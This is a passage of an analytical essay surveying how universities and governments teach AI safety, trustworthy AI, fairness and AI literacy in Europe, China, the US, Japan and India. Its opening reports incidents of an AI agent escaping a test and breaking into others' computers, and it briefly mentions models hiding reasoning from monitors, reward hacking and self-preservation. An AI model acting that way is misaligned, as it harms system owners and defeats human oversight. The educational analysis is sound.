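These incidents showed that an AI agent can leave a test and break into a stranger's computers, which a sceptic could previously have called speculation. However, the incidents at Anthropic were far from catastrophic, and they provide little evidence about whether a more capable system would do something irreversible. They support the claim that these systems can act outside human direction much more strongly than they support any particular estimate of the risk of extinction.

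Warnings from the companies are harder to assess. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Executives see unreleased models and internal test results, so their alarm deserves some weight, but they also have an interest in slowing rivals and impressing investors. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that in the same month as Amodei's proposal, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion.

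BlueDot's newer strategy course has a session on how to respond to "the Hugging Face incident", named after a company that hosts AI models. Teachers of catastrophic risk can now use recent cases in which agents caused harm, and critics can no longer say that such courses cover only future risks. But lessons about agents that break into computers don't help people harmed in other ways, such as job applicants rejected by a biased hiring model.

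## Safety as respect for rights, law and fairness

Some courses base their idea of safe AI on preventing harm to identifiable people and groups, such as a rejected job applicant who has a grievance and sometimes a legal claim. A system can harm people by discriminating against them, exposing their data, or making decisions that nobody can explain or answer for. Such harm already happens, usually because an organisation built or bought a system without enough care. The remedies are law, better design and human oversight, so lawyers, regulators and managers have to act as well as engineers.

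Teachers usually call this subject trustworthy AI, responsible AI or AI ethics, and people disagree about whether it belongs to AI safety.

### The seven requirements

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) are a common starting point in Europe. A group of experts completed them after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it.

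- *Human agency and oversight*: the system supports people's own decisions and rights, and people supervise it.
- *Technical robustness and safety*: it is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
- *Privacy and data governance*: its operators protect personal data and control the data's quality and who has access.
- *Transparency*: people can trace and explain its decisions, and users know that they are dealing with an AI system.
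- *Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness*: it avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities.
- *Societal and environmental well-being*: it benefits everyone, including future generations, and is sustainable.
- *Accountability*: someone is responsible for its results, auditors can examine it, and people it harms can get redress.

Safety is half of one of the seven requirements. Here safety and fairness are separate parts of trustworthiness, whereas the Safety Conception treats fairness as part of safety because discrimination is a harm. The difference is partly one of wording, but it affects what students expect. Students who sign up for a course on trustworthy AI may well be surprised by a lecture on models that deceive their developers, but not by one on disability access.

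In July 2020 the experts published a checklist that developers can use to assess their own systems against the requirements. The checklist helps teams notice questions they have overlooked, but it does much less to prevent them from judging their own systems too generously.

Technical courses tend to cover only some of the Commission's seven requirements. Tolias's (2026) *responsible AI*, a lecture for deep-learning students in Prague, also lists seven concerns, but replaces human oversight with intellectual property. The University of Tartu's *Advanced Trustworthy AI*, a four-week online course for software developers, starts with trustworthy AI requirements in practice and then covers bias. The environment gets little attention, although Télécom Paris' *Recent Advances in Responsible AI* includes frugality, the design of models that need less data and computing power.

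A programme that covers ethics may still teach too little about data. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (2026) examined 36 American programmes and found that 29 covered ethics, none covered sustainability, and only eight met the study's standard for teaching data provenance, roughly where data come from and what their limits are. The lack of provenance teaching is a serious gap because bias in medical models often starts with unsuitable data.

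### Turning legal words into tests

An engineer cannot test whether a system is "robust" or "fair" until somebody decides what would count as failing. ETH Zurich's autumn 2025 course on trustworthy AI included linking the EU's AI Act to technical evaluations as a topic. Dziedzic and Boenisch (2026) teach "Trustworthy Machine Learning" at Saarland University in Germany. TU Graz's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in Austria, puts more emphasis on formal proof, and Télécom Paris' *IA de confiance* ("Trustworthy AI") is a two-day course for working engineers. Together, these courses offer tests for five of the words in the guidelines.

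| Word | What students can test | Taught by |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Whether any small change to an input can alter the answer | ETH Zurich, TU Graz |
| Privacy | Whether an attacker can tell whose data trained the model | ETH Zurich, Dziedzic and Boenisch |
| Fairness | Whether groups have equal selection or error rates | TU Graz, Télécom Paris |
| Transparency | Whether an explanation matches what the model does | Télécom Paris |
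| Oversight | Whether a monitor notices when inputs stop resembling the training data | TU Graz |

The table has no row for accountability. Testing the model's outputs cannot show whether a manager must answer for a decision or whether the applicant can appeal, because both depend on the organisation.

Privacy has the most exact translation. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

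P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

With ε at 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11. A result that had a 10% chance without a patient's record has at most about an 11% chance with it, so anyone who studies the finished model learns very little about whether the patient was in the data. Developers achieve this by limiting each record's influence on training and adding random noise, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

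Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a hospital also needs a lawful ground for using the records, and patients can ask to see theirs. A model with a very small ε could still have been trained on records that the hospital had no right to use.

The word "trustworthy" in a course title can mislead, as "safety" can. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *Trustworthy AI* (2026) concentrates on attacks, privacy threats and misuse, so much of it would fit the attacker-based definition taught at Fudan and Zhejiang.

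### A fairness example

*Responsible Machine Learning*, a French master's course (Bellet and Vayatis, 2025), treats privacy, fairness and explainability as the three main ethical issues. Its reading list includes a proof that some reasonable fairness tests conflict with each other.

A court uses a program that flags defendants as likely to reoffend. It assesses 1,000 people from each of two groups.

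| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The program flags 80% of the people in each group who go on to reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. Yet someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as someone in group B who will not. The company that sells the program and a lawyer for group A could therefore argue opposite sides in court, both using accurate figures.

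The gap follows from arithmetic. If p is the share of a group who reoffend, c the share of reoffenders whom the program catches, and v the share of flags that are right, then

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × c × (1 − v)/v.

The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.05 for group B. If c and v are the same for both groups and the program catches at least one person, the false-positive rates can match only when p is also the same or the program makes no false flags.

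Developers can equalise the rates by giving up something else. To raise group B's rate to 20%, the program would have to wrongly flag another 120 people. That would help nobody, and only half the flags in group B would then be correct. Lowering group A's rate to 5% would normally mean flagging fewer people and missing more who reoffend. Télécom Paris lists choosing between incompatible fairness criteria among the skills it teaches, but the choice can't rest on statistics alone. A false flag is a grave injustice if it sends someone to prison, but if a flag brings an offer of help, the people the program misses may have the stronger complaint.

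EU law allows for this kind of judgement. A practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim, and error rates alone cannot establish that it is necessary.

The example also assumes that the court knows who reoffended. In practice it usually knows only whom the police rearrested. If the police watch group A more closely, part of the difference between 50% and 20% may come from policing, and a reader could not tell this from the table.

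Two of the technical courses have recently cut back on fairness. ETH Zurich gave it two of 13 sessions in 2024 and none in 2025, when watermarks and the evaluation of language models each got a session. Dziedzic and Boenisch planned an assignment on demographic parity (selecting the same share of each group), worth 10% of the mark, but set one on forging watermarks instead. They kept a question session and a tutorial on fairness. They also left security and governance out of the final exam, after students said it would be stressful to learn new material a week beforehand.

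The spread of chatbots may explain the change. Calculating an error rate requires a decision, such as hire or reject, and a correct answer to compare it with, but a chatbot produces paragraphs of text. Watermarks suit chatbots better, and they are also a way to meet the AI Act's requirement to label AI-generated content.

### A semester plan from six countries

Choosing between fairness tests requires some knowledge of statistics, law and ethics, which universities often teach to different students. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (Weuts, Bleher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a 17-week course that teaches all three together. Its seven authors work in Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Poland, the Philippines and China. They organise the technical problems around five types of failure.

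- *Representation*: the data give a distorted picture. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that had learned from male-dominated records to mark women down.
- *Specification*: the objective is a poor substitute for what people want, or the model learns a misleading shortcut. One model treated asthma as protection against dying of pneumonia, because doctors had given asthmatic patients more aggressive treatment.
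- *Generalisation*: the system meets conditions unlike its training, such as snow after a summer of driving.
- *Interaction*: users misunderstand the system or trust it too much.
- *Governance*: oversight fails, for instance because a model hides its reasoning from the people monitoring it.

Bias appears in the same list as reward hacking and the tendency of agents with different goals to seek resources or preserve themselves. The types overlap, since Weuts and colleagues discuss reward hacking under both specification and governance. They use "misuse" to mean applying a tool where nobody has validated it, which is more carelessness than the deliberate harm the word refers to in other courses.

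The first two weeks introduce AI and society, and the next three cover technical foundations. In weeks 6 to 8, students study the failures and practise bias audits. Weeks 9 and 10 cover law and include a moot court. Two weeks of ethics follow, then two on working with the people a system affects. In the last three weeks, teams carry out a project, simulate policy-making and present their results. Students spend only two weeks on law, one fewer than on technical foundations, but they return to it when they write compliance documents for the project.

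Weuts and colleagues compare European and Chinese rules as they stood in September 2025. The AI Act has four levels of risk. It bans some uses of AI and imposes duties such as documentation, data governance and human oversight on high-risk ones. China's interim measures on generative AI have no high-risk category. They put extra restrictions on services with "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning they could influence what people think or help them organise. A program that screens job applicants is high-risk under the AI Act, while a chatbot that discusses politics is a more obvious target for the Chinese measures. The comparison therefore shows students two kinds of harm, one to a person's rights and the other to public order.

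China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives people rights to see, correct and delete their data, much as the GDPR does, but it is also meant to promote the "reasonable use" of personal information. It requires separate consent only for riskier steps, such as publishing data or sending it abroad. Weuts and colleagues see this as a lower standard than the GDPR's. Their view somewhat overstates the contrast, because the GDPR lets organisations process data on several grounds other than consent.

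Unlike many advocates of ethics teaching, they also admit how each common approach can fail. Lists of principles help little when privacy and transparency conflict, and a university can adopt them for show. Ethics exercises inside programming courses, as at Harvard and Stanford, depend heavily on whether the instructor knows any ethics. Projects with users may focus on one product and miss wider questions of power. Their own plan combines all three approaches, but they report no classroom trial of it.

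### What surveys of courses have found

In *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026) examined whether existing courses connect the technical side of AI with its effects on society. They started with three courses in an AI degree programme at their own institution and looked for more in public registries, including a collection of syllabuses by Casey Fiesler, who studies technology ethics. They screened titles for terms such as "machine learning" and "algorithmic", then read the course materials. To qualify, a course had to centre on AI systems, cover social effects such as bias or privacy, and provide enough detail to analyse. Sixteen courses qualified, and the paper reports on six of them.

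The study coded the courses for technical systems, societal harms and workforce skills, such as communication and reasoning about the people affected. A skill counted if the syllabus named it or if students had to practise it.

All six courses covered societal harms, as eligibility required, but they did so in different ways. Courses with more algorithmic detail explained the harms more clearly but covered communication and governance less. Courses with stronger social criticism often discussed a harm at length without fully explaining the mechanism behind it. Courses best connected the system, the harm and workforce skills in projects or case studies that dealt with all three together. Teachers often expected these skills but seldom assessed them explicitly.

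Zare and colleagues describe these as early patterns from work in progress. Three of the six courses come from one degree programme, and published materials may differ from what happens in class. The mismatch between rigour and criticism is plausible, but six courses are too few to show how common it is.

Earlier surveys covered more courses in less detail. *More Than "If Time Allows"* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) drew on two older collections. Fiesler and colleagues had built one of them from syllabuses that instructors volunteered. Of 31 standalone courses on AI ethics at American universities, 87% covered bias, 55% law and policy, 32% privacy, and 26% the future of AI, a category that included superintelligence. The other collection covered nearly 200 courses in AI, machine learning and data science at leading departments, and only 12% of the technical ones mentioned any ethical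 topic. The samples differ too much from the 2026 study's to calculate a trend.

Even courses on fairness have few texts in common. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) studied 24 American syllabuses. The most popular main text, Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, appeared in four. Fairness was a frequent theme, but the word "justice" was uncommon. In the court example, fairness would concern the program's error rates, while justice would also concern why group A has more arrests and whether the court should use the program.

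Andrews and colleagues used a language model to score the syllabuses from the viewpoints of four imaginary evaluators, such as an instructor and a department chair. At one stage the model invented syllabuses. The researchers checked the model's counts by hand, so the counts deserve more trust than the scores.

### One field or two?

Much of this teaching counts as AI safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, but most of it doesn't under the Catastrophic Conception. In practice, universities also have to decide whether the same students should learn about both discrimination and loss of control.

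The strongest argument for one field is that the problems have similar causes. The hiring model that rejects women and the chatbot that gives confident wrong answers both learned what their training rewarded. Engineers can look for the fault in similar ways, by testing unusual cases and studying what the model responds to internally. If the pattern Zare and colleagues describe is widespread, separate teaching also produces engineers who can measure a harm but can't explain it to a regulator, and critics who can't say which part of the system to change.

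Differences in evidence and remedies are better reasons for keeping the two fields separate. Discrimination has victims, records and court judgments, so students can learn from cases, which they can't do with a catastrophe that has never happened. Rights also work differently from risks. If a welfare agency's program refuses someone a benefit and nobody can tell them why, they have a legitimate complaint even if the refusal was correct, though a calculation of expected harm might show no loss. In such a calculation, a large enough danger elsewhere can outweigh any number of small injustices. Rights are supposed to prevent that, so teachers of rights have good reason to be wary of a merged field that judges everything by expected harm.

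Some courses teach both fairness and alignment, often in different weeks. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes an undergraduate course at the University of Texas at Austin that covers bias and fairness in week 10 and "AI Alignment and Existential Threats" in week 13. The University of Neuchâtel (2026) lists alignment alongside robustness, transparency, fairness and privacy in a Swiss master's seminar. Topic lists like these don't show whether the courses connect the two subjects.

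An assignment could connect fairness to reward hacking by having students train the court program only to equalise false-positive rates. The program could then meet that goal by flagging extra members of group B at random, which would be reward hacking and also unjust to the people it flagged.

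## What governments teach officials, pupils and the public

Teaching that states require or provide reaches far more people than specialist courses do. Harvard's course on AI safety had 65 students in 2025. By the end of that year, nearly 120,000 students had taken the general AI courses that Beijing's city government organises for first-years, according to *国内外人工智能通识课程建设实践* (2026), a survey of such courses by Fang Wei, a computer scientist at Jiangnan University. Most people who receive state teaching will use AI systems, buy them or be affected by their decisions, but will never train a model. States therefore teach them about national security, legal compliance or sensible use, and seldom about how to defend or align a model.

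### National-security education in China

China's Ministry of Education (2018) extended national-security education to every stage of schooling in its *Opinions on Strengthening National Security Education*. The ministry's guidelines, *大中小学国家安全教育指导纲要* (2020), start in primary school, where pupils form an idea of the country and learn basic facts about its security. Under the guidelines, students at every stage should learn to put the national interest first. Xinhua's *China releases guidelines on national security education* (2020) summarises the content as national interests in various areas, threats to them and ways to protect them.

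In 2024 the ministry told universities to offer the subject as a "public basic course" (公共基础课), which Chinese universities normally require of students in every degree. The official textbook is *国家安全教育大学生读本* ("National Security Education: A Reader for University Students"). When Guangdong's education department (2025) invited lecturers to submit model lessons, it told them to use the reader. Its notice describes the aim as getting official doctrine "into textbooks, into classrooms and into minds".

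Xi Jinping set out China's national security doctrine, the "holistic view of national security", in 2014. *筑牢国家防线，共护国家安全*, a handout from a college of art and design, lists 20 fields of security, including food, finance, the deep sea and the polar regions. Political security comes first, AI nineteenth and data last. The order of the last few probably reflects when officials added them, but political security is deliberately placed first. The State Council Information Office's white paper, *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), has a section headed "keep political security in first place".

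Southeast University in Nanjing offered an elective based on the reader in spring 2025. Its outline, *通识选修课 MOOC《当代大学生国家安全教育》课程介绍*, describes a 32-hour course with an introduction and ten chapters on the doctrine, the protection of "key fields" and students' own duties. All five teachers come from the China People's Police University. Even if they divided the 32 hours equally among the handout's 20 fields, AI would get little more than an hour and a half, so they could tell students that AI is a matter of national security but would hardly have time to explain how a backdoor works.

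Chinese researchers Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan describe in more detail what political security means for AI in *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理* ("How AI Affects Political Security"). They say AI puts ideology, the political system and the state's sovereignty over its networks at risk. They worry that it will draw some users away from mainstream ideology and weaken their support for political institutions. One remedy they propose is for people to check what recommendation algorithms promote.

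On this account, the algorithm harms the state even though nobody has attacked it, so a teacher of model security would find no attack to study. The algorithm may also be giving users exactly what they want, so a teacher of alignment might find no fault in it. Zhang and Xu wrote a research article, not a course text, but their concerns match the priority the white paper gives to political security.

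Students also learn to think of AI as a means of protecting the state. 国际关系学院's *2025年首届“智安杯”大学生国家安全案例大赛竞赛手册* (2025) describes a 2025 contest on "AI and national security" whose slogan presented AI in this way.

### A lecture for the Politburo

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's 24 top officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. The guest lecturer was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI. Zheng is an expert in computer vision and pattern recognition who has rarely discussed large models in public.

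In his speech, Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase the Chinese government had not used about AI before. He called for laws and ethical guidelines, and for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. AI Safety in China considers this one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document, though the earlier ones were very vague. The official summary of the session mentions neither generative AI nor artificial general intelligence. Early warning and emergency response would be useful against a model that had escaped its developers' control, a wave of deepfakes or a power grid failure, so it's unclear from the speech which of these worried the leadership.

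Ten days earlier, on the annual National Security Education Day, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin had published an essay in the party journal *Qiushi*. He wrote that AI was developing explosively, that advanced countries were maliciously trying to stop others from catching up, and that new technologies could change the global balance of power. He wanted AI to be "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". AI Safety in China takes this as a sign that he was concerned about loss of control. That may be right, but the slogan is too common to prove it, and "controllable" can also mean that China controls the technology and does not depend on foreign suppliers.

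In February 2025, Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued in a journal managed by the *People's Daily* that China should treat existential risks from AI as a matter of national security. The Chinese definition could therefore expand to cover catastrophe while keeping its focus on the state. But Lu was making a recommendation to policymakers, which doesn't show that students learn this view.

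### The "AI + Education" plan

On 2 April 2026, China's Ministry of Education and four other government bodies issued the *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (《“人工智能+教育”行动计划》). It calls for AI to become a general foundation course at universities, with different textbooks for different groups of subjects. It also adds AI to the examination for new teachers and promises courses for the general public. Most of its sixteen points are about using AI or training people to use it, and the last is about safety.

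In that last point, *anquan* covers two tasks that need quite different skills. One is reviewing the output of educational models to ensure it is "positive and healthy" (积极健康). The other is protecting "model algorithms, data resources, infrastructure and application systems" (模型算法、数据资源、基础设施、应用系统). The white paper uses the term in a third sense, political security.

| Meaning of *anquan* | Wording | Example of a failure |
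|---|---|---|
| Political | "political security in first place" (white paper) | A news app draws readers away from official ideology |
| Content | "positive and healthy" output (action plan) | A teaching model gives pupils unsuitable or forbidden answers |
| Technical | protection of models, data, infrastructure and applications (action plan) | An attacker poisons the data that a school's model learns from |

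A model can be secure in one sense but not in another. A teaching model that always follows the official line might still leak pupils' records, and one that no hacker can break into might write an essay that censors would reject. The political and content categories overlap a good deal because forbidden answers are often political, but content review also covers material, such as pornography, that most countries keep from children.

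The plan also calls for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, almost the same list as in Xi's speech to the Politburo a year earlier. The dangers it lists for schools, however, are forgery and fraud, academic cheating, excessive competition over exams, and leaks of private information.

In the plan, the five government bodies also want national models for education to improve in "value alignment" (价值对齐), logical reasoning, and safety and ethics. They want a large model for ideological and political teaching too. The plan doesn't define the values, but in that setting they must at least include official ones. This answers the question of whose intentions count much more definitely than most alignment courses do, although many of their teachers would object to the answer.

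### What general AI courses say about safety

The general courses the plan would extend to all undergraduates spend little time on safety. Beijing's course has four modules, on basic knowledge, algorithms, new developments and practical work. Nanjing University requires first-years to take a core course, which they pass by taking part in at least eight lectures or practical sessions. None of the ten sessions Fang Wei lists has safety or security in its title, though one of the required sessions is about AI and human society. Nanjing has also developed 224 more specialised courses, including "AI Ethics and Governance" and "AI and the Rule of Law".

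General courses that cover risk often leave it to a final chapter on ethics, which is the easiest chapter for a lecturer to drop when the term runs short. Jiangnan's own course has eight chapters, and the last covers risks from data, algorithms and applications. The online platform 超星尔雅 (Chaoxing Erya) has a twelve-chapter course with lecturers from Fudan, Nanjing, Zhejiang and other leading universities, and its final chapter is "AI Ethics Challenges and Governance".

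Whether students learn about ethics may also depend on their degree. *Zhejiang University's General AI Curriculum* describes three versions of an introductory course, one for science and engineering students, one for liberal arts students with some programming experience, and one for liberal arts students with none. The description mentions ethics and social responsibility only for the last group. The engineering students may well learn about ethics too, but it is odd to stress the subject most to the last group, since they are the least likely to build an AI system.

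A model syllabus at Xi'an Jiaotong University, *XX大学本科生课程教学大纲*, introduces risk earlier. Its first aim is that students know basic AI concepts and pay attention to the security, privacy and legal risks of AI systems. The other four aims concern programming, computing environments, machine learning and the use of large models. Textbooks also vary. *人工智能通识* ("General AI"), by Sun Fuquan and Tang Siyuan (2025), covers data privacy and algorithmic bias. According to its publisher's summary, *人工智能导论* ("Introduction to AI"), by Gou Jin and Ying Hui (2025), has eleven chapters, none of which is about ethics or safety, and the last explains how to use an AI office program.

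Xiong's *Teaching an Entire Generation AI* analyses a seven-volume textbook series from East China Normal University Press that runs from primary school to university. Younger pupils debate who is responsible when a self-driving car has an accident. In the final volume, students make a deepfake to see what effect it could have, then discuss privacy, bias and misinformation.

These topics have more in common with European courses on trustworthy AI than with the national-security course. A Chinese undergraduate may therefore learn in one required course that AI is a matter of state security, and in another that its main risks are biased algorithms and leaked data. The two subjects have separate teachers and textbooks. National labels are especially misleading here because these two Chinese courses differ more from each other than a general AI course in China does from one in Hong Kong.

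### Hong Kong University's compulsory course

Since September 2025, all new undergraduates at the University of Hong Kong must pass a course in AI literacy to graduate. According to Fang Wei, the course has thirteen one-hour lectures, with small-group tutorials, in five modules: the basics of AI, programming, language models, applications across subjects, and ethics and social impact.

The first module gives a scientific account of what AI can and cannot do, so that students don't have to rely on social media or company publicity. In the second, students learn some Python, but since AI can now write the code, the main skill is reading, checking and correcting it. The ethics module covers intellectual property, academic honesty, biased algorithms, privacy and the proper use of AI in coursework and research.

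In the five Hong Kong modules, the threat is mostly students' misplaced trust in a machine, and the remedy is to check its work. None of the modules covers national security. The National Security Law of 2020 requires Hong Kong's universities to teach that subject, but students learn about it separately from AI, as they do in mainland China.

### The European duty to train staff

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on 2 February 2025, made employers responsible for AI literacy. In its original form, it applied to providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them at work. Both had to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operated AI systems on their behalf.

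The level of AI literacy required by Article 4 of the EU's AI Act depended on what people already knew, where they would use the system and whom it would affect. A bank whose recruiters rank applicants with an AI tool would have to teach them more than a shop where someone drafts advertisements with a chatbot. But the European Commission said in its published answers to questions about Article 4 that staff who use a chatbot this way should still know about specific risks such as hallucination. The article set no syllabus, minimum hours or exam, and the Commission did not ask for certificates.

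The EU AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge people need to use AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition includes people affected by AI systems, but Article 4 required training only for those who worked for a provider or deployer. Training on bias would therefore reach a recruiter who uses an AI system, but not an applicant who is rejected.

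In November 2025 the Commission proposed to relieve companies of this general duty, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Instead, the Commission and the member states would encourage companies to train their staff. The Commission argued that a broad and imprecise duty is a burden, especially for small firms. This criticism is fair, because the rule requires "sufficient" training without saying how much that is, though clearer guidance could also have dealt with the problem. The European Parliament and the Council must agree on the final text before it becomes law, and they can restore what the Commission takes out. Employers therefore need to check the consolidated text of the Act rather than rely on guides from 2025.

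The proposal kept a stricter duty for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people must understand the system's limits, guard against their tendency to trust it too much, and be able to disregard its output or stop it. The Commission also wanted the rules for high-risk systems to apply later than planned.

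### American training for federal buyers

The United States began with the officials who buy AI. The AI Training Act, which President Biden signed in October 2022, directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, to provide a training programme for the acquisition workforce. That workforce includes contracting officers and people who manage programmes, test systems or estimate costs.

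The programme must cover how AI works, how it can benefit the government, what risks it poses, how to reduce them, and future trends, including those that matter for national security. The Act names two risks, discrimination and threats to privacy. Staff should also learn about efforts to create and identify AI that is "reliable, safe, and trustworthy", terms the Act does not define. OMB must update the programme at least every two years and measure participation.

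Training buyers makes sense because an agency has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. It can then demand error rates for different groups of people, or forbid the supplier to train other models on the agency's records. After signing, it may have to pay for such changes or do without them.

OMB issued two further memoranda in April 2025, under President Trump. One requires agencies to train people who operate "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that largely determine decisions that seriously affect someone's rights or safety. The other directs buyers to protect government data and avoid depending on a single supplier. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and OMB followed with guidance in December. Buyers who learned in 2023 to look for discrimination now also have to look for political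 slant. Like China's content review, the order restricts what a model may output, but it applies to what the government buys, not to what companies may offer the public.

American teaching about AI for pupils and the public has concentrated on skills. An executive order of April 2025 promotes AI education in schools through teacher training and a national student competition, largely to keep the country competitive. In February 2026 the Department of Labor published a framework for workers' AI literacy, which includes how to direct AI tools, check their output and use them responsibly.

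### Reporting, complying, buying and refusing

Suppose a welfare office's chatbot wrongly tells some disabled people they cannot claim a benefit, and a clerk notices. Training courses differ on what the clerk should do next.

China's National Security Law of 2015 requires citizens to report signs of activities that endanger national security, but bad advice about benefits would not normally count. The clerk would have a clearer reason to report the chatbot if it were sending residents' records abroad. A general AI course could help the clerk recognise the error as bias. A graduate of the Hong Kong course would have learned to check the chatbot's answer before relying on it.

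The American Act would have helped most before the office bought the chatbot, if the buyer had asked how well it answered disabled people's questions. Under Article 4, the employer should have told the clerk that chatbots make things up. If the system also assessed claims, the European rules on high-risk systems and the American memorandum on high-impact AI would both call for human oversight, so someone would need to be able to reject its output.

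Officials need authority as well as knowledge to reject a chatbot's answer. A clerk who knows the answer is wrong may still let it stand if the office expects forty cases a day and each correction takes half an hour. A literacy course cannot solve this problem on its own. The European requirement that overseers have both training and authority at least reflects it.

Governments can count the people they have trained much more easily than they can find out whether those people act differently. Beijing publishes the number of students who take its courses, Nanjing gives a pass for taking part, and OMB has to measure participation. A better test would give trained and untrained clerks the same mix of right and wrong chatbot answers, with the usual forty cases to finish, and count how many wrong answers each group corrects.

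## How Japan, India and other countries adapt imported courses

Outside China, the United States and the European Union, teachers of AI safety usually start with materials written by others. In Japan, India, Singapore and parts of Africa and Latin America, they take their account of what could go wrong largely from American and European sources, then choose which parts to combine and which local laws or examples to add. None of their courses defines safety in a wholly new way.

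### Seven Wednesday mornings in Japan

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a graduate course the three developed at a private science and engineering university in Japan. They first compared six foreign courses and programmes with three Japanese ones, rating how much structured technical practice each included, such as red-teaming, bias audits or replicating a paper. They rated the courses at Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon "Yes", BlueDot Impact "Partial", and Princeton and MIT "Limited". The three Japanese entries were also rated "Limited", with a note that one of them varies. Tan and colleagues conclude that Japanese teaching leans towards ethics and AI literacy, and that few courses there show students how to evaluate a system.

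Tan and colleagues call their comparison of Japanese and foreign courses illustrative, and it can't be more than that, because all six foreign entries are American or British. Princeton's rating is odd, because they also credit its students with coding projects that replicate or extend safety papers. Part of the gap also depends on how AI safety is defined. One of the Japanese entries is a University of Tokyo course on AI and social justice, whose students discuss hiring, policing and welfare. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count much of that as AI safety, but Tan and colleagues class it as ethics. They define safety education as learning to recognise common failures, plan simple evaluations and propose practical remedies.

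The course fits a 14-week term into seven sessions of three and a half hours. In 2024 it had 35 students, including exchange students, in seven groups.

| Week | Lectures and talks | Group work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine-learning fundamentals | Reading notes |
| 2 | Neural networks and basic generative models | Discussion of overfitting and other training problems |
| 3 | Invited talk on building a transformer; overview of alignment | Preparing the midterm |
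| 4 | Invited talk on agent foundations and corrigibility (a system's willingness to accept correction) | Midterm presentations |
| 5 | Outer and inner alignment | Discussion of training from written principles and of steering models |
| 6 | Evaluation tools, governance and AGI; invited talk on agent safety | Preparing the final report |
| 7 | Questions from the whole class | Final presentations and report |

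Students write no code because their backgrounds differ too much. For the midterm, each team picks a failure such as hallucination and outlines the risk, some ways to test for it, and one or two remedies. The final project is a longer plan that also identifies who might be harmed and what would count as success. It counts for 50% of the mark, the midterm for 30%, and attendance for 20%. The teams design tests but do not have to run them, so Tan and colleagues' course might well be rated "Limited" on the scale they applied to other courses.

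Tan and colleagues have adapted the teaching method to their students much more than the list of risks. They justify the course by present-day problems such as hallucination, bias and prompt injection, but weeks 3 to 6 are mostly about alignment, in the same terms that BlueDot and MIT AI Alignment use. They also cite a 2021 survey in which unemployment made up 58% of Japanese students' moral concerns about AI, and malicious AI only 3%, but the weekly plan has no session on jobs.

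At the end of the course, 19 of the 35 students answered an anonymous survey. Sixteen said they had at least "somewhat achieved" the aim of reasoning about ethics and safety, and two said they had not achieved it at all. The figures were the same for machine-learning fundamentals and knowledge of applications. Sixteen were satisfied with the course, and 15 rated their engagement as high. In comments, some asked for coding or fewer guest lectures.

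The survey was small and 16 students didn't reply, so even in this one class, the share who felt they had achieved the safety aim could be anywhere from 46% to 91%. The answers also record what students believed about their own learning, and a student can become more confident about evaluating AI systems without getting better at it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test students before and after the course or have the reports marked blind.

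One group later turned its project into a paper for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. That is an achievement for a course without programming, though it is little evidence of how well the other six groups did. For the next version, Tan and colleagues plan short demonstrations by the instructor, introductory videos and fewer guest talks.

### A national course in India

Kumaraguru, Ravindran and Rajkumar's *Responsible & Safe AI Systems* (2024) reached far more people. The three computer scientists, from IIIT Hyderabad and IIT Madras, taught it in English from July to October 2024 on NPTEL, India's national platform for online engineering courses. It was free, lasted twelve weeks and required no earlier course in AI. Its outline includes material from all four definitions of the problem, which specialist courses elsewhere tend to separate.

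| Where the harm comes from | Topics in the Indian course | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Adversarial examples, attacks on Go-playing programs, poisoning | 1–4 |
| Wrongly specified or learned goals | Goal misspecification, misgeneralisation, interpretability | 1–4 |
| Powerful systems or people who misuse them | Misuse, "rogue AGI", power-seeking, deception | 1–2, 7–8 |
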